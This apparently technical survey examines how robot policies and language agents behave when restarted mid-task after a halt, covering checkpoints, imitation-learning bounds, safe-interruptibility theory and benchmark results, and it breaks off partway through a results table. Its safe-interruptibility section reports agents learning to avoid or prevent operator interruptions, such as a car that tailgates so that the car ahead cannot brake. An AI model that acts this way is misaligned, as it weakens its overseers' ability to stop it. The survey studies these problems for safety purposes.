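# What learned policies do when resumed mid-task after an external halt

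## What changes for a learned policy when it is stopped and restarted

Resumption after an external halt means restarting a learned policy partway through a task after a person, a safety system or a fault has stopped it. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes and remembers to its next action. In a learned policy, training shapes that rule, mostly using data from tasks that ran from start to finish. A warehouse robot that restarts after a worker leaves its path, or a programming assistant that continues after its user approves a command, may therefore face a situation that was not in its training data. How much this matters depends on what changed during the stop and what the restart preserves.

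### Policies and their training

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took at each recorded observation. The demonstrator is often a person steering the robot by remote control. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own actions. It tries them, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. With either method, the training data covers some situations well and others hardly at all. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift. For example, demonstrators seldom stop with the arm halfway to a mug, so a cloned policy may have few examples of how to continue from rest at that point.

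Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot executes part or all of it before taking a new camera image. The largest policies of this type are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) call the number of predicted actions the prediction horizon and the number the robot executes before the next prediction the execution horizon, which is often about half as long. A shorter execution horizon lets the robot respond sooner to anything new but makes its movement less consistent, with jerks between chunks. Many of these robots also stand still briefly while a computer works out the next chunk, and Black and colleagues warn that even these pauses change the robot's dynamics and so cause distribution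 shift.

A language agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading their results. It fits the same definition of a policy, with text as the observation and a tool call as the action. The model keeps no record between steps. Its harness, the software around the model, runs the tool calls, stores the history and gives it to the model at every step. After a restart, the agent has only what the harness saved and what it can find out again with its tools.

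### What counts as an external halt

An external halt is a mid-task stop that the policy did not choose. A robot may halt because somebody pressed the emergency stop or a remote pilot took the controls. For language agents, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) lists human approvals, crashes and pre-emption (when the computer is taken away for other work) as causes. Some halts end without a human decision. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 permits a robot that stopped for a nearby operator to resume automatically under defined conditions.

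*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) formalizes interruption for a drone whose policy a supervisor can override. It builds on a definition by Orseau and Armstrong that has three terms. A function I(Hₜ) governs whether an interruption begins after the history Hₜ, a number θₜ scales the probability that it takes effect, and a rule π^INT selects the actions while it lasts. The paper adds a termination function ζ(Hₜ, ℓ), the probability that control returns to the policy after ℓ steps. In the simplest halt, π^INT is "do not move". The policy may keep proposing actions, but the system executes none of them.

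An emergency stop acts on the motors and works whatever the policy predicts, but a stop that the policy makes itself depends on the policy's own output and can be unreliable. *DeRail* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of the instruction "remain still", then switched to that instruction in the middle of ten simulated table-top tasks. The robot continued to move substantially.

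A change of goal is also distinct from a halt, although the two often occur together. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a user revises a request while an agent is working through a website, and the benchmark scores the agent on the final version. The agent has to drop part of its old plan, whereas after a plain halt the old plan may still be right. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a navigating agent interrupts a sequence of tasks to carry out an inserted one, then returns to the rest of the sequence. The agent keeps its progress but resumes from wherever the inserted task left it.

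Research on shutdown and correction mostly concerns incentives. Researchers working on corrigibility look for agents that accept correction without manipulating the people who correct them, and those working on safe interruptibility look for learning methods that give an agent no reason to seek or prevent interruptions. Conrad and colleagues point out that this literature examines interruptions during training but not during deployment. An agent that accepts every halt could still act unsafely after the restart, for example by flying into another aircraft.

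A restart can be unsafe even after a successful halt. *Physical AI* distinguishes between safe-state recovery, which removes the immediate hazard; task recovery, which restores the conditions for reaching the goal; and task resumption, which continues the work. For example, a robot can be safe at rest while the object it needs is out of reach under the table.

### What may no longer match

The resume state is everything the policy bases its actions on when it restarts. It includes the outside world, the policy's body or workspace, its memory, its instructions, any queued actions and the current time. After a halt, these parts may no longer be consistent with one another.

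A robot arm may be reaching for a mug when a person steps into its work area and a safety controller stops it. A coding agent may be stopped after it edits a function but before it runs the test, either because the harness crashes or because it has to wait overnight for a user to approve the test command.

| Part of the resume state | Robot arm stopped during a reach | Coding agent stopped between an edit and its test |
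|---|---|---|
| Outside world | The person has moved the mug | A colleague has changed the shared code that the function calls |
| Body or workspace | The arm has lost its speed and has sagged a little | The edited file is still there, but the test database is no longer running |
| Memory | Stored images show the mug in its old place | The saved history ends just before the edit |
| Queued actions | The rest of the chunk leads to the old place | The test command is still waiting, with the name of a file that has since moved |
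| Clock | The time limit for the task has kept running | An access token has expired overnight |
| Instructions | The operator now wants a different mug | The user approves the test and adds a new requirement |

The halt itself can change the robot's posture. Under IEC 60204-1, emergency stops generally end by cutting power to the motors, though *Physical AI* notes exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards. An arm without power may settle under its own weight unless brakes hold it. A walking robot cannot just freeze, so *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses a separate learned policy to bring a humanoid to rest, along with an estimate of whether stopping is still feasible. The task policy then restarts from a posture produced by a stopping policy that had no information about the task.

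A coding agent's equivalent of a body is its workspace, the files and running programs it acts on. Most harnesses save checkpoints, which are records of progress from which a run can continue. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes framework checkpoints that keep the conversation history, workflow progress and pending steps, but leave out the workspace. The history and the files can then come from different moments. The harness in *AgentSPEX* (2026) reduces this mismatch by also saving the state of the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent's commands run) after each completed step.

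An interruption can disrupt a policy's memory even when nothing is wrong in its environment. A recurrent policy keeps a running summary of the past and updates it at each step as zₜ = F(zₜ₋₁, oₜ), where oₜ is the new observation. During an override the updates continue, but the observations come from manoeuvres that the policy did not select. To isolate this effect, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted drone into an uninterrupted one at the same position and with the same current observation. The copied memory alone raised the collision rate by 4.6% after control was returned. Language agents more often restart with no memory at all. *NORA* (2026), which describes an agent for spatial data science, notes that sessions of the coding agent Claude Code retain nothing from one invocation to the next. Without a written record, a five-round procedure that crashes in round three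 must restart from round one.

After a restart, it can be hard to tell which queued actions have already run. Khan compared how the documentation of popular agent frameworks, the software kits from which developers build harnesses, addresses this problem. According to the documentation, CrewAI resumes without re-running completed work, while LlamaIndex Workflows may replay earlier work, so developers should make it safe to repeat. LangGraph stores the results of completed tasks and reuses them, but Khan found that completed work ran again after the operating system had killed the process, though not after an approval pause. Repeating the coding agent's edit does no harm if it replaces one line with another, but if it appends a line, the file ends up with two copies of that line.

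The current time is the only thing that every halt changes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 language models and found that they often fail to account for the time between messages when they decide whether to call a tool again. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a stored conversation about an appointment and a follow-up question from a month or more after the appointment date. Even when the agent had looked up the current date, it still treated the appointment as something to prepare for in 42 of 92 answers. Some harnesses therefore put an age limit on saved state, and *NORA* gives 24 hours as an example.

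### Three ways to resume

Continuing in place means that the policy goes on from the halted state with its memory intact. This preserves all progress and requires no reconstruction, but it leaves the policy to notice and correct every mismatch listed in the table. For example, the arm may finish its old chunk and close the gripper on air before it takes another image. In a small variation that removes only this risk, the controller discards the queue, so the policy has to plan again from a fresh observation. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tests both versions on a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out five instructions in a row.

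Rewinding returns the policy, and sometimes its surroundings, to an earlier saved point. If the coding agent's history and files both go back to the moment before the edit, they agree again, and the agent can repeat the edit from a familiar position. If only the history goes back, rewinding creates a new mismatch, because the file holds an edit the agent has no record of. *Safe to Resume?* explains that resuming from an earlier checkpoint in LangGraph reruns all later steps, including their model and tool calls. If one of those steps sent an email, the email will go out again.

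A robot can only partly rewind a task. A controller can drive the arm back to its starting pose and restore the policy's memory from that moment, but if a person has moved a mug, it stays where they put it. Rewinding also loses progress. Pakdamansavoji found that when the camera view or something else the robot sees had changed mid-task, all ten tested policies succeeded less often after such a rewind than when they continued in place. Even a simulator may not rewind exactly. Restoring a saved state in CALVIN shifts it by up to one centimetre, so Pakdamansavoji replays every run from the beginning instead.

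Handover is resumption by a different policy, or by the same model without its earlier memory. It discards stale memories and queued actions, but also useful knowledge. When Conrad and colleagues reset the drone's memory as the policy regained control, the drone collided more often than when it kept its disturbed memory. A language agent can receive notes from its predecessor. *ContinuityBench*, a framework for testing agents on half-finished tasks, compares agents given no earlier context, a structured summary, or a summary with the full list of past actions. Notes that are wrong or out of date create a new mismatch between the agent's information and the actual state of the task. For example, if a summary lists a function as fixed when nobody has run the test, the new agent could skip the test.

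### Pure pauses and pauses with changes

In a pure pause, time passes and any motion stops, but everything else, including the mug, the files, the memory and the instructions, stays the same. In a pause with changes, at least one of these differs at the restart. If a policy fails after a pure pause, the stop itself caused the failure, while a failure after a pause with changes may only show that the policy copes badly when the mug is moved, whether or not it is paused at the time.

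Few studies test a pure pause. The nearest for robots, *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), made a simulated arm hold its position for a fixed time after every five actions, as if it were waiting for a slow computer, and extended the deadline to make up for the lost steps. When the target was almost still, holds of 200 milliseconds changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. When the target was a basket moving at ten centimetres per second, one model dropped an object into it in 48.5% of runs with the holds, against 81.5% when the arm kept moving during the wait. The images used to choose the actions were on average equally old in both conditions, so the difference comes largely from the arm falling behind the basket while it stood still. These holds are far shorter than an operator's pause and recur throughout the task. After each one, the arm also acts on an image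 from before the hold, whereas a robot restarted by an operator could take a new image first.

Other experiments vary something other than a pause, which limits what their results show about pausing. The cleanest use matched runs, which are identical up to one chosen moment, so that later differences come from what the experimenter changed there. Pakdamansavoji included a null control that replays a run up to that moment, changes nothing and lets the policy continue. In 290 of 293 such runs, the outcome of every instruction stayed the same. This confirms that the method adds little noise, but no time passes in the simulated world during the control, so it does not test a pause.

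*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of table-top tasks, comes closer but is harder to interpret. It disturbs a task mid-run, for instance by moving the target, replaying an old action chunk or briefly taking over the arm. In one comparison, it then pauses the robot before the policy continues. The pause raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 percentage points for four policies and lowered it by 15.7 points for a fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. For the four that gained, success after the pause was close to the undisturbed level whatever the disturbance. The pause may have outlasted or cancelled the disturbance, in which case the gain is little evidence of how well the policies adapt. With the pause, OpenVLA-OFT fell to roughly half its undisturbed success under almost every disturbance, which suggests that the pause itself did harm.

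Among the language-agent studies, Su and colleagues come closest to testing a pause alone, because they keep the conversation fixed and change only the date. However, their agents answer a returning user and have no half-finished action to complete. *ContinuityBench* interrupts unfinished work, and average success falls from 41.7% to 28.0%. But each restart is a handover, so the drop combines the effects of stopping and of losing the original context. Success might fall much less for an agent that resumed with its context intact.

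## Theory: errors after a restart and the effect of interruptions on learning

Experiments with pure pauses are rare, but mathematical results give some idea of what to expect after a halt. Imitation learning theorists have worked out how much a cloned policy's errors can compound over its remaining steps, and reinforcement learning theorists have studied whether interruptions during training distort what an agent learns. Few of them considered restarts, so applying their results to restarts requires extra assumptions.

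### How small mistakes grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose N steps remain, and each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). The policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. Until its first mistake, the policy is in states that the demonstrator would also have reached, so ε describes it correctly. Adding up the chances over N steps, the probability of at least one mistake is at most Nε. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, and in the worst case every remaining step is bad, which costs at most N. Multiplying the two gives:

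extra cost ≤ Nε × N = N²ε

In general, the quadratic bound cannot be improved. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems where the cost does grow quadratically. They also proved that the growth becomes linear if ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches.

Their proof imagines that the policy takes the first k steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Moving the switch one step later puts one more action in the policy's hands. If the policy agrees with the demonstrator at that step, the cost stays the same. If it disagrees, the cost rises by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Disagreements happen with average probability ε, so moving the switch from the first step to the last adds up to:

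extra cost ≤ u × N × ε

The size of u depends on the task. If the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant. If the policy can break the mug, u may be as large as N, and the bound is again N²ε. A low error rate in the states the policy itself reaches requires training data from those states. DAgger collects this data by asking the demonstrator what to do in them.

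Even a policy trained in this way has no guarantee after a restart. Its "own states" are the ones it reaches by acting from the beginning without a stop. A halt can leave it in a state that its actions did not produce, for example if the arm sags while the power is off or the mug is moved. Unless the training runs included halts, the policy may have no more data about such a state than an ordinary clone.

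### A worked example

Suppose that a policy has 200 steps left and makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step. It cannot recover, so every step from the first mistake onwards is bad. Step k is good only if the policy has made no mistake in the first k steps, so it is bad with probability 1 − 0.999^k. The expected number of bad steps is the sum of these probabilities:

Σ (1 − 0.999^k) for k = 1 to 200 = 200 − 999 × (1 − 0.999^200) ≈ 200 − 181.2 = 18.8

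The bound N²ε gives 40, about twice as much, because it treats all 200 steps as affected by a mistake, even when the mistake comes near the end.

Now suppose that the policy has just restarted after a halt, and there is a 10% chance that the resume state is already unfamiliar. In that case all 200 steps are bad. Otherwise the policy faces the same 18.8 as before:

0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 18.8 ≈ 36.9

The restart has added about 18 bad steps, almost as many as the policy's ordinary mistakes over the whole remainder of the task.

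An ability to recover changes these numbers a great deal. Let a policy in an unfamiliar state have a 10% chance of getting back to familiar ones at each step, so that a detour lasts about ten steps. If bₖ is the probability that step k is bad, then:

bₖ = 0.9 × bₖ₋₁ + 0.001 × (1 − bₖ₋₁)

Over 200 steps, this gives a total of 1.9 bad steps from a familiar start and 11.8 from an unfamiliar one. With the same 10% chance of an unfamiliar resume state, the total is 0.1 × 11.8 + 0.9 × 1.9 ≈ 2.9, so the restart adds only about one bad step. The table repeats the calculation for halts at other points in the task.

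| Steps left | No recovery: ordinary mistakes | No recovery: added by the restart | With recovery: ordinary mistakes | With recovery: added by the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 32.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Without recovery, doubling the steps from 200 to 400 multiplies the ordinary mistakes by 3.7 but slightly less than doubles the mistakes caused by the restart. A halt late in a task therefore adds few bad steps in total, but many compared with the mistakes the policy would have made anyway. With recovery, the number of mistakes caused by the restart hardly depends on how much of the task is left. The ordinary mistakes then also fit the linear bound uNε, which is 10 × 200 × 0.001 = 2 with u at about 10.

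The example's inputs are invented, and the 10% matters most. It can't be inferred from the training error because it depends on what happens during the halt. The recovery rate is also less transferable than the example suggests, because a policy that corrects its own small errors may be unable to recover if somebody rearranged the scene while it was off.

### Later results on task length and continuous actions

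Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning does not have to get worse as tasks get longer. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to the action the demonstrator took. Developers train language models with the same loss. Assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and that one of the |Π| candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall in expected reward is at most:

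8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. If a task's only reward is 1 for success at the end, R stays at 1 however long the task is. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

This is compatible with the N²ε bound, which takes ε as given. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so under these assumptions the error per step falls as the task gets longer. For this to hold, the policy has to share what it learns across all steps, as nearly all current policies do, instead of using separate parameters for each step. If the demonstrator's behaviour varies, as a person's does, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task length when every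 step carries reward.

For a restart, the guarantee's important assumption is that the policy begins where demonstrations begin. If a text-only agent's history, files and instructions all survive a pause, its run continues as an ordinary run would, and the guarantee still covers it. A robot arm, however, loses its speed even in a pure pause, so it may resume from a state that no demonstration passed through.

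All these results count how often a policy exactly matches the demonstrator, which makes sense for a choice between words or buttons. A robot's motor commands are continuous, and a learned policy almost never reproduces them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured mistakes by their size and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They constructed tasks of N steps in which a policy's excess loss in use is at least a constant times 1.05^N times the error achievable on demonstrations, up to a fixed ceiling. Over 200 steps, 1.05^N is about 17,000. This happens even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away on its own.

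In a simplified version of their argument, a single number x is the deviation from the demonstrated path. At each step the deviation becomes ξρx + u, where u is the policy's correction, ρ is greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The demonstrator stays on the path, so the sign of ξ cannot be learned from the demonstrations. Near the path, any smooth policy behaves like u = kx for some k, so each step multiplies the deviation by either k + ρ or k − ρ. For any k, at least one of these factors has magnitude greater than 1, so the deviation keeps growing for at least one sign of ξ. In the full construction, the system would settle down if the policy did nothing, and the learned corrections destabilize it. When Simchowitz and colleagues tried this in simulation, random actions did better than every learned policy.

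In an ordinary run, the policy has no deviation to amplify until it makes a small mistake. If the arm sags by five millimetres during a halt, the policy starts with a deviation when it resumes. The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not show that a real arm would diverge, only that a good fit to the demonstrations cannot rule out divergence.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem. If the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path, the bound grows roughly in proportion to N. Action chunks also help, because the policy does not react during a chunk, which gives the deviation time to shrink if the system is stable. Chunking should therefore help after an arm has sagged, but not after somebody has moved a mug, since the mug will not drift back. For systems that are unstable without control, they prove that there are tasks on which every method that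 learns only from demonstrations fails.

### When training never covered the resume state

The 10% branch of the worked example assumed that every step in an unfamiliar state is bad. It made this harsh assumption because a low training error places no limit on mistakes in states that training left out. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) expresses this using the ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the demonstrator did.

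Let p(s) be the share of training steps spent in state s, q(s) the share after a restart, and e(s) the policy's error rate there. If q(s)/p(s) is never larger than some number C, then:

error rate after the restart = Σ q(s)e(s) ≤ C × Σ p(s)e(s) = Cε

The overlap condition requires that every state that can occur after the restart also occurred in training, and not too rarely. For runs without a restart, Spencer and colleagues bound the extra cost by NCuε or N²ε, whichever is smaller.

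An arm at rest halfway to the mug might make up one in a thousand training steps but one in ten of the steps after a restart. C would then be at least 100, and the policy could choose wrongly every time it is in this state and still have an average training error of 0.001. If the state never occurred in training, C is infinite, and a policy with no training error could still do anything there. The N²ε bound doesn't help either, because its proof assumes that the policy starts in a state the demonstrator might have been in. The only bound left is the trivial one of at most N errors in N steps.

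Spencer and colleagues suspect that a finite C is fairly common in real applications, because demonstrators vary their behavior enough to cover most of the situations a learner encounters. This is plausible for a policy's own errors but less so for halts, which demonstrations seldom contain.

A policy can still work when no bound applies. Taken literally, the condition would fail in every real run, because no two camera images are identical, yet neural networks often work well on images close to those they were trained on. How close the images must be depends on the network, and only a test can show whether the policy works.

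### Memory as part of the state

In all of these bounds, a state must include everything the policy uses to choose its action. For a policy with memory, the state is the pair (o, z) of the current observation and the memory, so the overlap condition applies to pairs. Training can contain many images of an arm halfway to a mug and many steps with an empty memory, but no step with both, because the memory is empty only when a task begins, when the arm is in its starting pose. Clearing the memory after the arm has stopped halfway therefore gives the policy a pair that was absent from training.

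This may be why Conrad and colleagues' drone collided more often when they reset its memory than when they left it disturbed, although their experiment did not isolate the cause. Keeping the memory can also create new pairs if the stored images no longer match the scene. The theory gives no reason to think that either resetting or keeping the memory is always worse.

A policy that receives its own last action as an input has a very short memory, but even that can cause errors. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on human driving. People who are braking are usually still braking a moment later, so the policy learns to repeat its previous action. If it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues argue that this is distribution shift, made worse because the policy's output feeds back into its input, whereas other researchers had attributed it to the policy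 confusing causes with correlations.

An external halt could set off the same loop even if the policy makes no mistake. If the control software records the halt as the policy's own last action, a policy that has learned to repeat its actions may stay where it is after the operator releases it. Whether this happens could depend on what the software writes into the action history while the robot is stopped, a detail few developers would think of as part of the policy.

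### Interruptions during learning

The policies discussed so far no longer learn, but some agents keep learning while in use, so interruptions become part of their training data. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the danger with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The shutdowns reduce the average reward for going out, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although nobody intended to change its task.

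Their interruption scheme combines the three terms I, θₜ and π^INT into one rule for choosing an action a after a history h:

INT^θ(π)(a|h) = θₜI(h) × π^INT(a|h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) × π(a|h)

The agent follows the interruption rule with probability θₜI(h) and otherwise follows its own policy π. θₜ is a property of the agent, not the operator, and limits how likely the agent is to comply once somebody has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong call π safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it comes to act in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

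Two standard learning methods differ on this test. Both Q-learning and Sarsa estimate Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, each method shifts its estimate towards a target, in which γ is a discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

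If an interruption forces the next action, a′, its low value enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can collect 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving on through a state where an interruption can force it to take a worthless action. With γ = 0.5, moving on is worth 2 without interruptions and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that treats them as part of the task stays where it is. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the a′ in the target from the agent's own policy, regardless of which action the agent was forced to take.

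The proofs for both methods assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink suitably. Reachability excludes permanent damage, such as a broken mug. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, so θₜ has to start below 1 and approach it slowly. An agent that always stopped at the warehouse door would never learn what was behind it. Under one permitted schedule, θₜ = 1 − c/log t with c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether these results extend to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating Q.

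When there are several agents, one can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which keeps Adam from braking. Giving each car a safely interruptible learning method does not solve this.

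El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with one that does not require agents to reach an optimal policy. Agents must still keep exploring indefinitely, and the chance of any update to Q must not depend on θ. Agents that observe everyone's actions meet this definition if they use Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions do not, because the same action earns different rewards depending on whether their partner was interrupted. They can meet it by discarding every step at which anyone was interrupted, provided a signal marks those steps. However, an agent that discards every step leading into a certain state will conclude that it cannot reach that state.

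These theorems concern bias in what an agent learns, not how well it performs after a restart. The distinction disappears in the limit, because an agent that has tried every action in every state infinitely often has also practised from every possible resume state. An agent with a realistic amount of training lacks that coverage, so it could be free of any bias from interruptions and still have hardly any experience of starting from a standstill mid-task.

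The two aims can conflict. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network may overfit the states that interruptions push an agent into. They suggest training more often on experience recorded long after the last interruption. But the agent would then train less on the steps just after a restart, which it needs in order to learn to resume.

Orseau and Armstrong come closest to discussing resumption in their conclusion, where they mention interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a one-hour stop at 2 a.m. every day. They want the agent to prepare its current tasks so that the stop does them little harm, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

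### Whether the task clock should run during a halt

Many tasks have a time limit, and a halt raises the question of whether the time spent stopped should count towards it. The answer depends on the kind of limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, though they do not discuss halts. Some tasks have a real deadline, so the remaining time is part of the state. In other tasks the limit exists only during training, where it cuts experience into short episodes to give the agent more variety.

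One of their examples shows why a real deadline belongs in the state. A car in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. If it stays in the queue, it moves up one place with probability 50% at each step. If it overtakes, it moves up with probability 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to wait when it has plenty of time and overtake when it has little. An agent that can't see it can only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each place in the queue.

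Suppose the car halts with five places to go. If the exit has a real closing time, the clock must keep running during the halt, or the car will wait in the queue until it is too late. If the limit was only a training device, the clock should stop, or the car will hurry needlessly when it restarts. Assuming that a failed attempt without a collision leaves the car where it was, overtaking all the way gives it only a (8/9)⁵ ≈ 55% chance of arriving, whereas by waiting it would get there eventually. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports treating some limits as training devices. For tasks where the aim is to finish as quickly as possible, it recommends treating the time limit as an adjustable setting of the learning system rather than as part of the problem.

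Software can miscount the time left after a halt even if nobody decided how the clock should treat halts. Pardo and colleagues note that when the time limit never varies, an agent can count the time since the episode began. If it counts its own steps, the count doesn't advance during a halt, so it overstates the time left before a real deadline. If the restart also clears the agent's memory, the count may go back to zero. Running the clock correctly can bring back the overlap problem, because an agent that has always made steady progress may never have been far from its goal with little time left.

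The same distinction affects how an agent should learn from a training run that an operator cuts short. At a real ending, such as a fall, no further reward can follow, so the learning target is only the last reward r. At a timeout, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the state the agent had reached, because the task could have continued. They extend this to any ending the environment did not cause, which would include an external halt. Leaving that value out would teach the agent to expect no further reward from the states where operators stop it, similar to the effect of the rain in the warehouse example.

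In experiments with a simulated one-legged hopper, an agent trained in this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million. An agent trained to treat its time limit as a real deadline learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little more distance. If an operator stopped that second agent in the last moments of an episode and then gave it more time, it would resume in the middle of a fall.

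A single system may need both kinds of clock. A coding agent's access token expires overnight whether or not the agent is running, but if the developer limited the agent's working time only to catch endless loops, that limit need not count a night when the agent was halted.

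## Simulated robots compared with and without a change in mid-task

Two simulator benchmarks from autumn 2026 come close to testing how robot policies cope with resuming in an unfamiliar state. In both, a policy starts a task, the simulator changes something partway through, and the policy continues in place with its memory and queued actions intact. Neither benchmark halts the robot, so they test the effect of changes that could occur during a pause, but not the effect of the pause itself.

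### Losses after a single change

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares 8,000 matched pairs of runs for each of fourteen released policies. In each pair, a simulated arm begins the same table-top task twice with the same actions. One run then continues undisturbed. In the other, the simulator makes one lasting change when the gripper first comes within 18 centimetres of the object it is approaching. The simulator may move the target or its destination, add an obstacle or clutter, shift the camera, corrupt the images, or alter the lighting or colours.

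Every policy succeeded less often after a change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate after a change, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 points, but it completed only 26.1% of its tasks without a change, and it failed 56.1% of those when there was a change.

Moving the target did the most harm to eleven of the fourteen policies and lowered every policy's score by at least 23.9 points, whereas new lighting never lowered a score by more than 7.6. Some weaknesses were specific to particular policies. The camera shift lowered X-VLA's score by 55.9 points but hardly changed HiMem-WAM's. Moving a mug while a robot is halted will probably do more harm than switching on a lamp, but developers would have to test their own policy to be sure.

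Outdated plans could explain part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues recorded every step for six policies, which executed a median of two to seven queued actions after the change before taking a new image. Taking images more often should help if those actions caused the failures, but success after a change stayed 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points below success without one in all 18 settings the researchers tried across four policies. X-VLA did worse the more often it took an image. After a change, it completed 39.2% of tasks when it executed 16 actions per image and only 10.8% when it executed two, perhaps partly because it also planned just two actions at a time in the second setting.

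Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of a change matters by comparing a camera shift in mid-task with the same shift before the first action. All three policies they tested this way did better with the later shift. X-VLA completed 12.4% of tasks instead of 1.3%, π0.5 55.3% instead of 51.3%, and HiMem-WAM 72.6% instead of 68.8%. The progress they made with the familiar view apparently helped. However, a policy that starts with the new view moves differently from the first step, so the two runs share no history and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing.

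### A third run to separate timing from the change itself

Pakdamansavoji solved this problem in CALVIN-MAX (November 2026) by adding a third matched run. The five instructions in a CALVIN chain are short tasks, such as turning off a light or stacking one block on another, with a limit of 360 steps each. In CALVIN-MAX, a change arrives during one of the five. Each case has three runs, which are identical until that instruction begins:

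- Unchanged run: the policy carries out the instruction undisturbed.
- Early-change run: the change is already in place when the instruction begins.
- Mid-motion run: the policy starts as in the unchanged run, and the same change arrives later, usually when the gripper comes within six centimetres of the object. This is typically about halfway through the instruction.

Let B be the success rate on the affected instruction in the unchanged runs, P in the early-change runs and M in the mid-motion runs. Then:

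M − B = (P − B) + (M − P)

The left side, M − B, is the total effect of the change. P − B is the effect of the changed world itself, which would be present even if the policy had never run in the old one. M − P is the effect of timing. The equation is exact because P cancels out. The effect of timing combines several factors that can offset each other. In mid-motion, a policy has made progress, but it has less time left, and its queue and memory come from the old scene.

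Pakdamansavoji used 672 cases to form his hypotheses, then fixed the hypotheses and analysis code before running ten released policies on 1,526 new cases each. Of these, 1,377 use the same eight types of change as LIBERO-MAX. The table gives success rates in per cent and effects in percentage points for those 1,377 cases. Some sums are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Policy | Unchanged | Early change | Mid-motion | Total effect | Changed world | Timing |
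|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 92.7 | 84.6 | 88.2 | −4.6 | −8.1 | +3.6 |
| Seer-Large | 85.1 | 77.3 | 79.6 | −5.5 | −7.8 | +2.3 |
| X-VLA | 81.8 | 69.6 | 73.2 | −8.6 | −12.2 | +3.6 |
| MoDE | 79.3 | 71.2 | 73.6 | −5.7 | −8.1 | +2.5 |
| π0.5 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | +1.0 |
| UniVLA | 71.5 | 59.8 | 61.7 | −9.8 | −11.7 | +1.9 |
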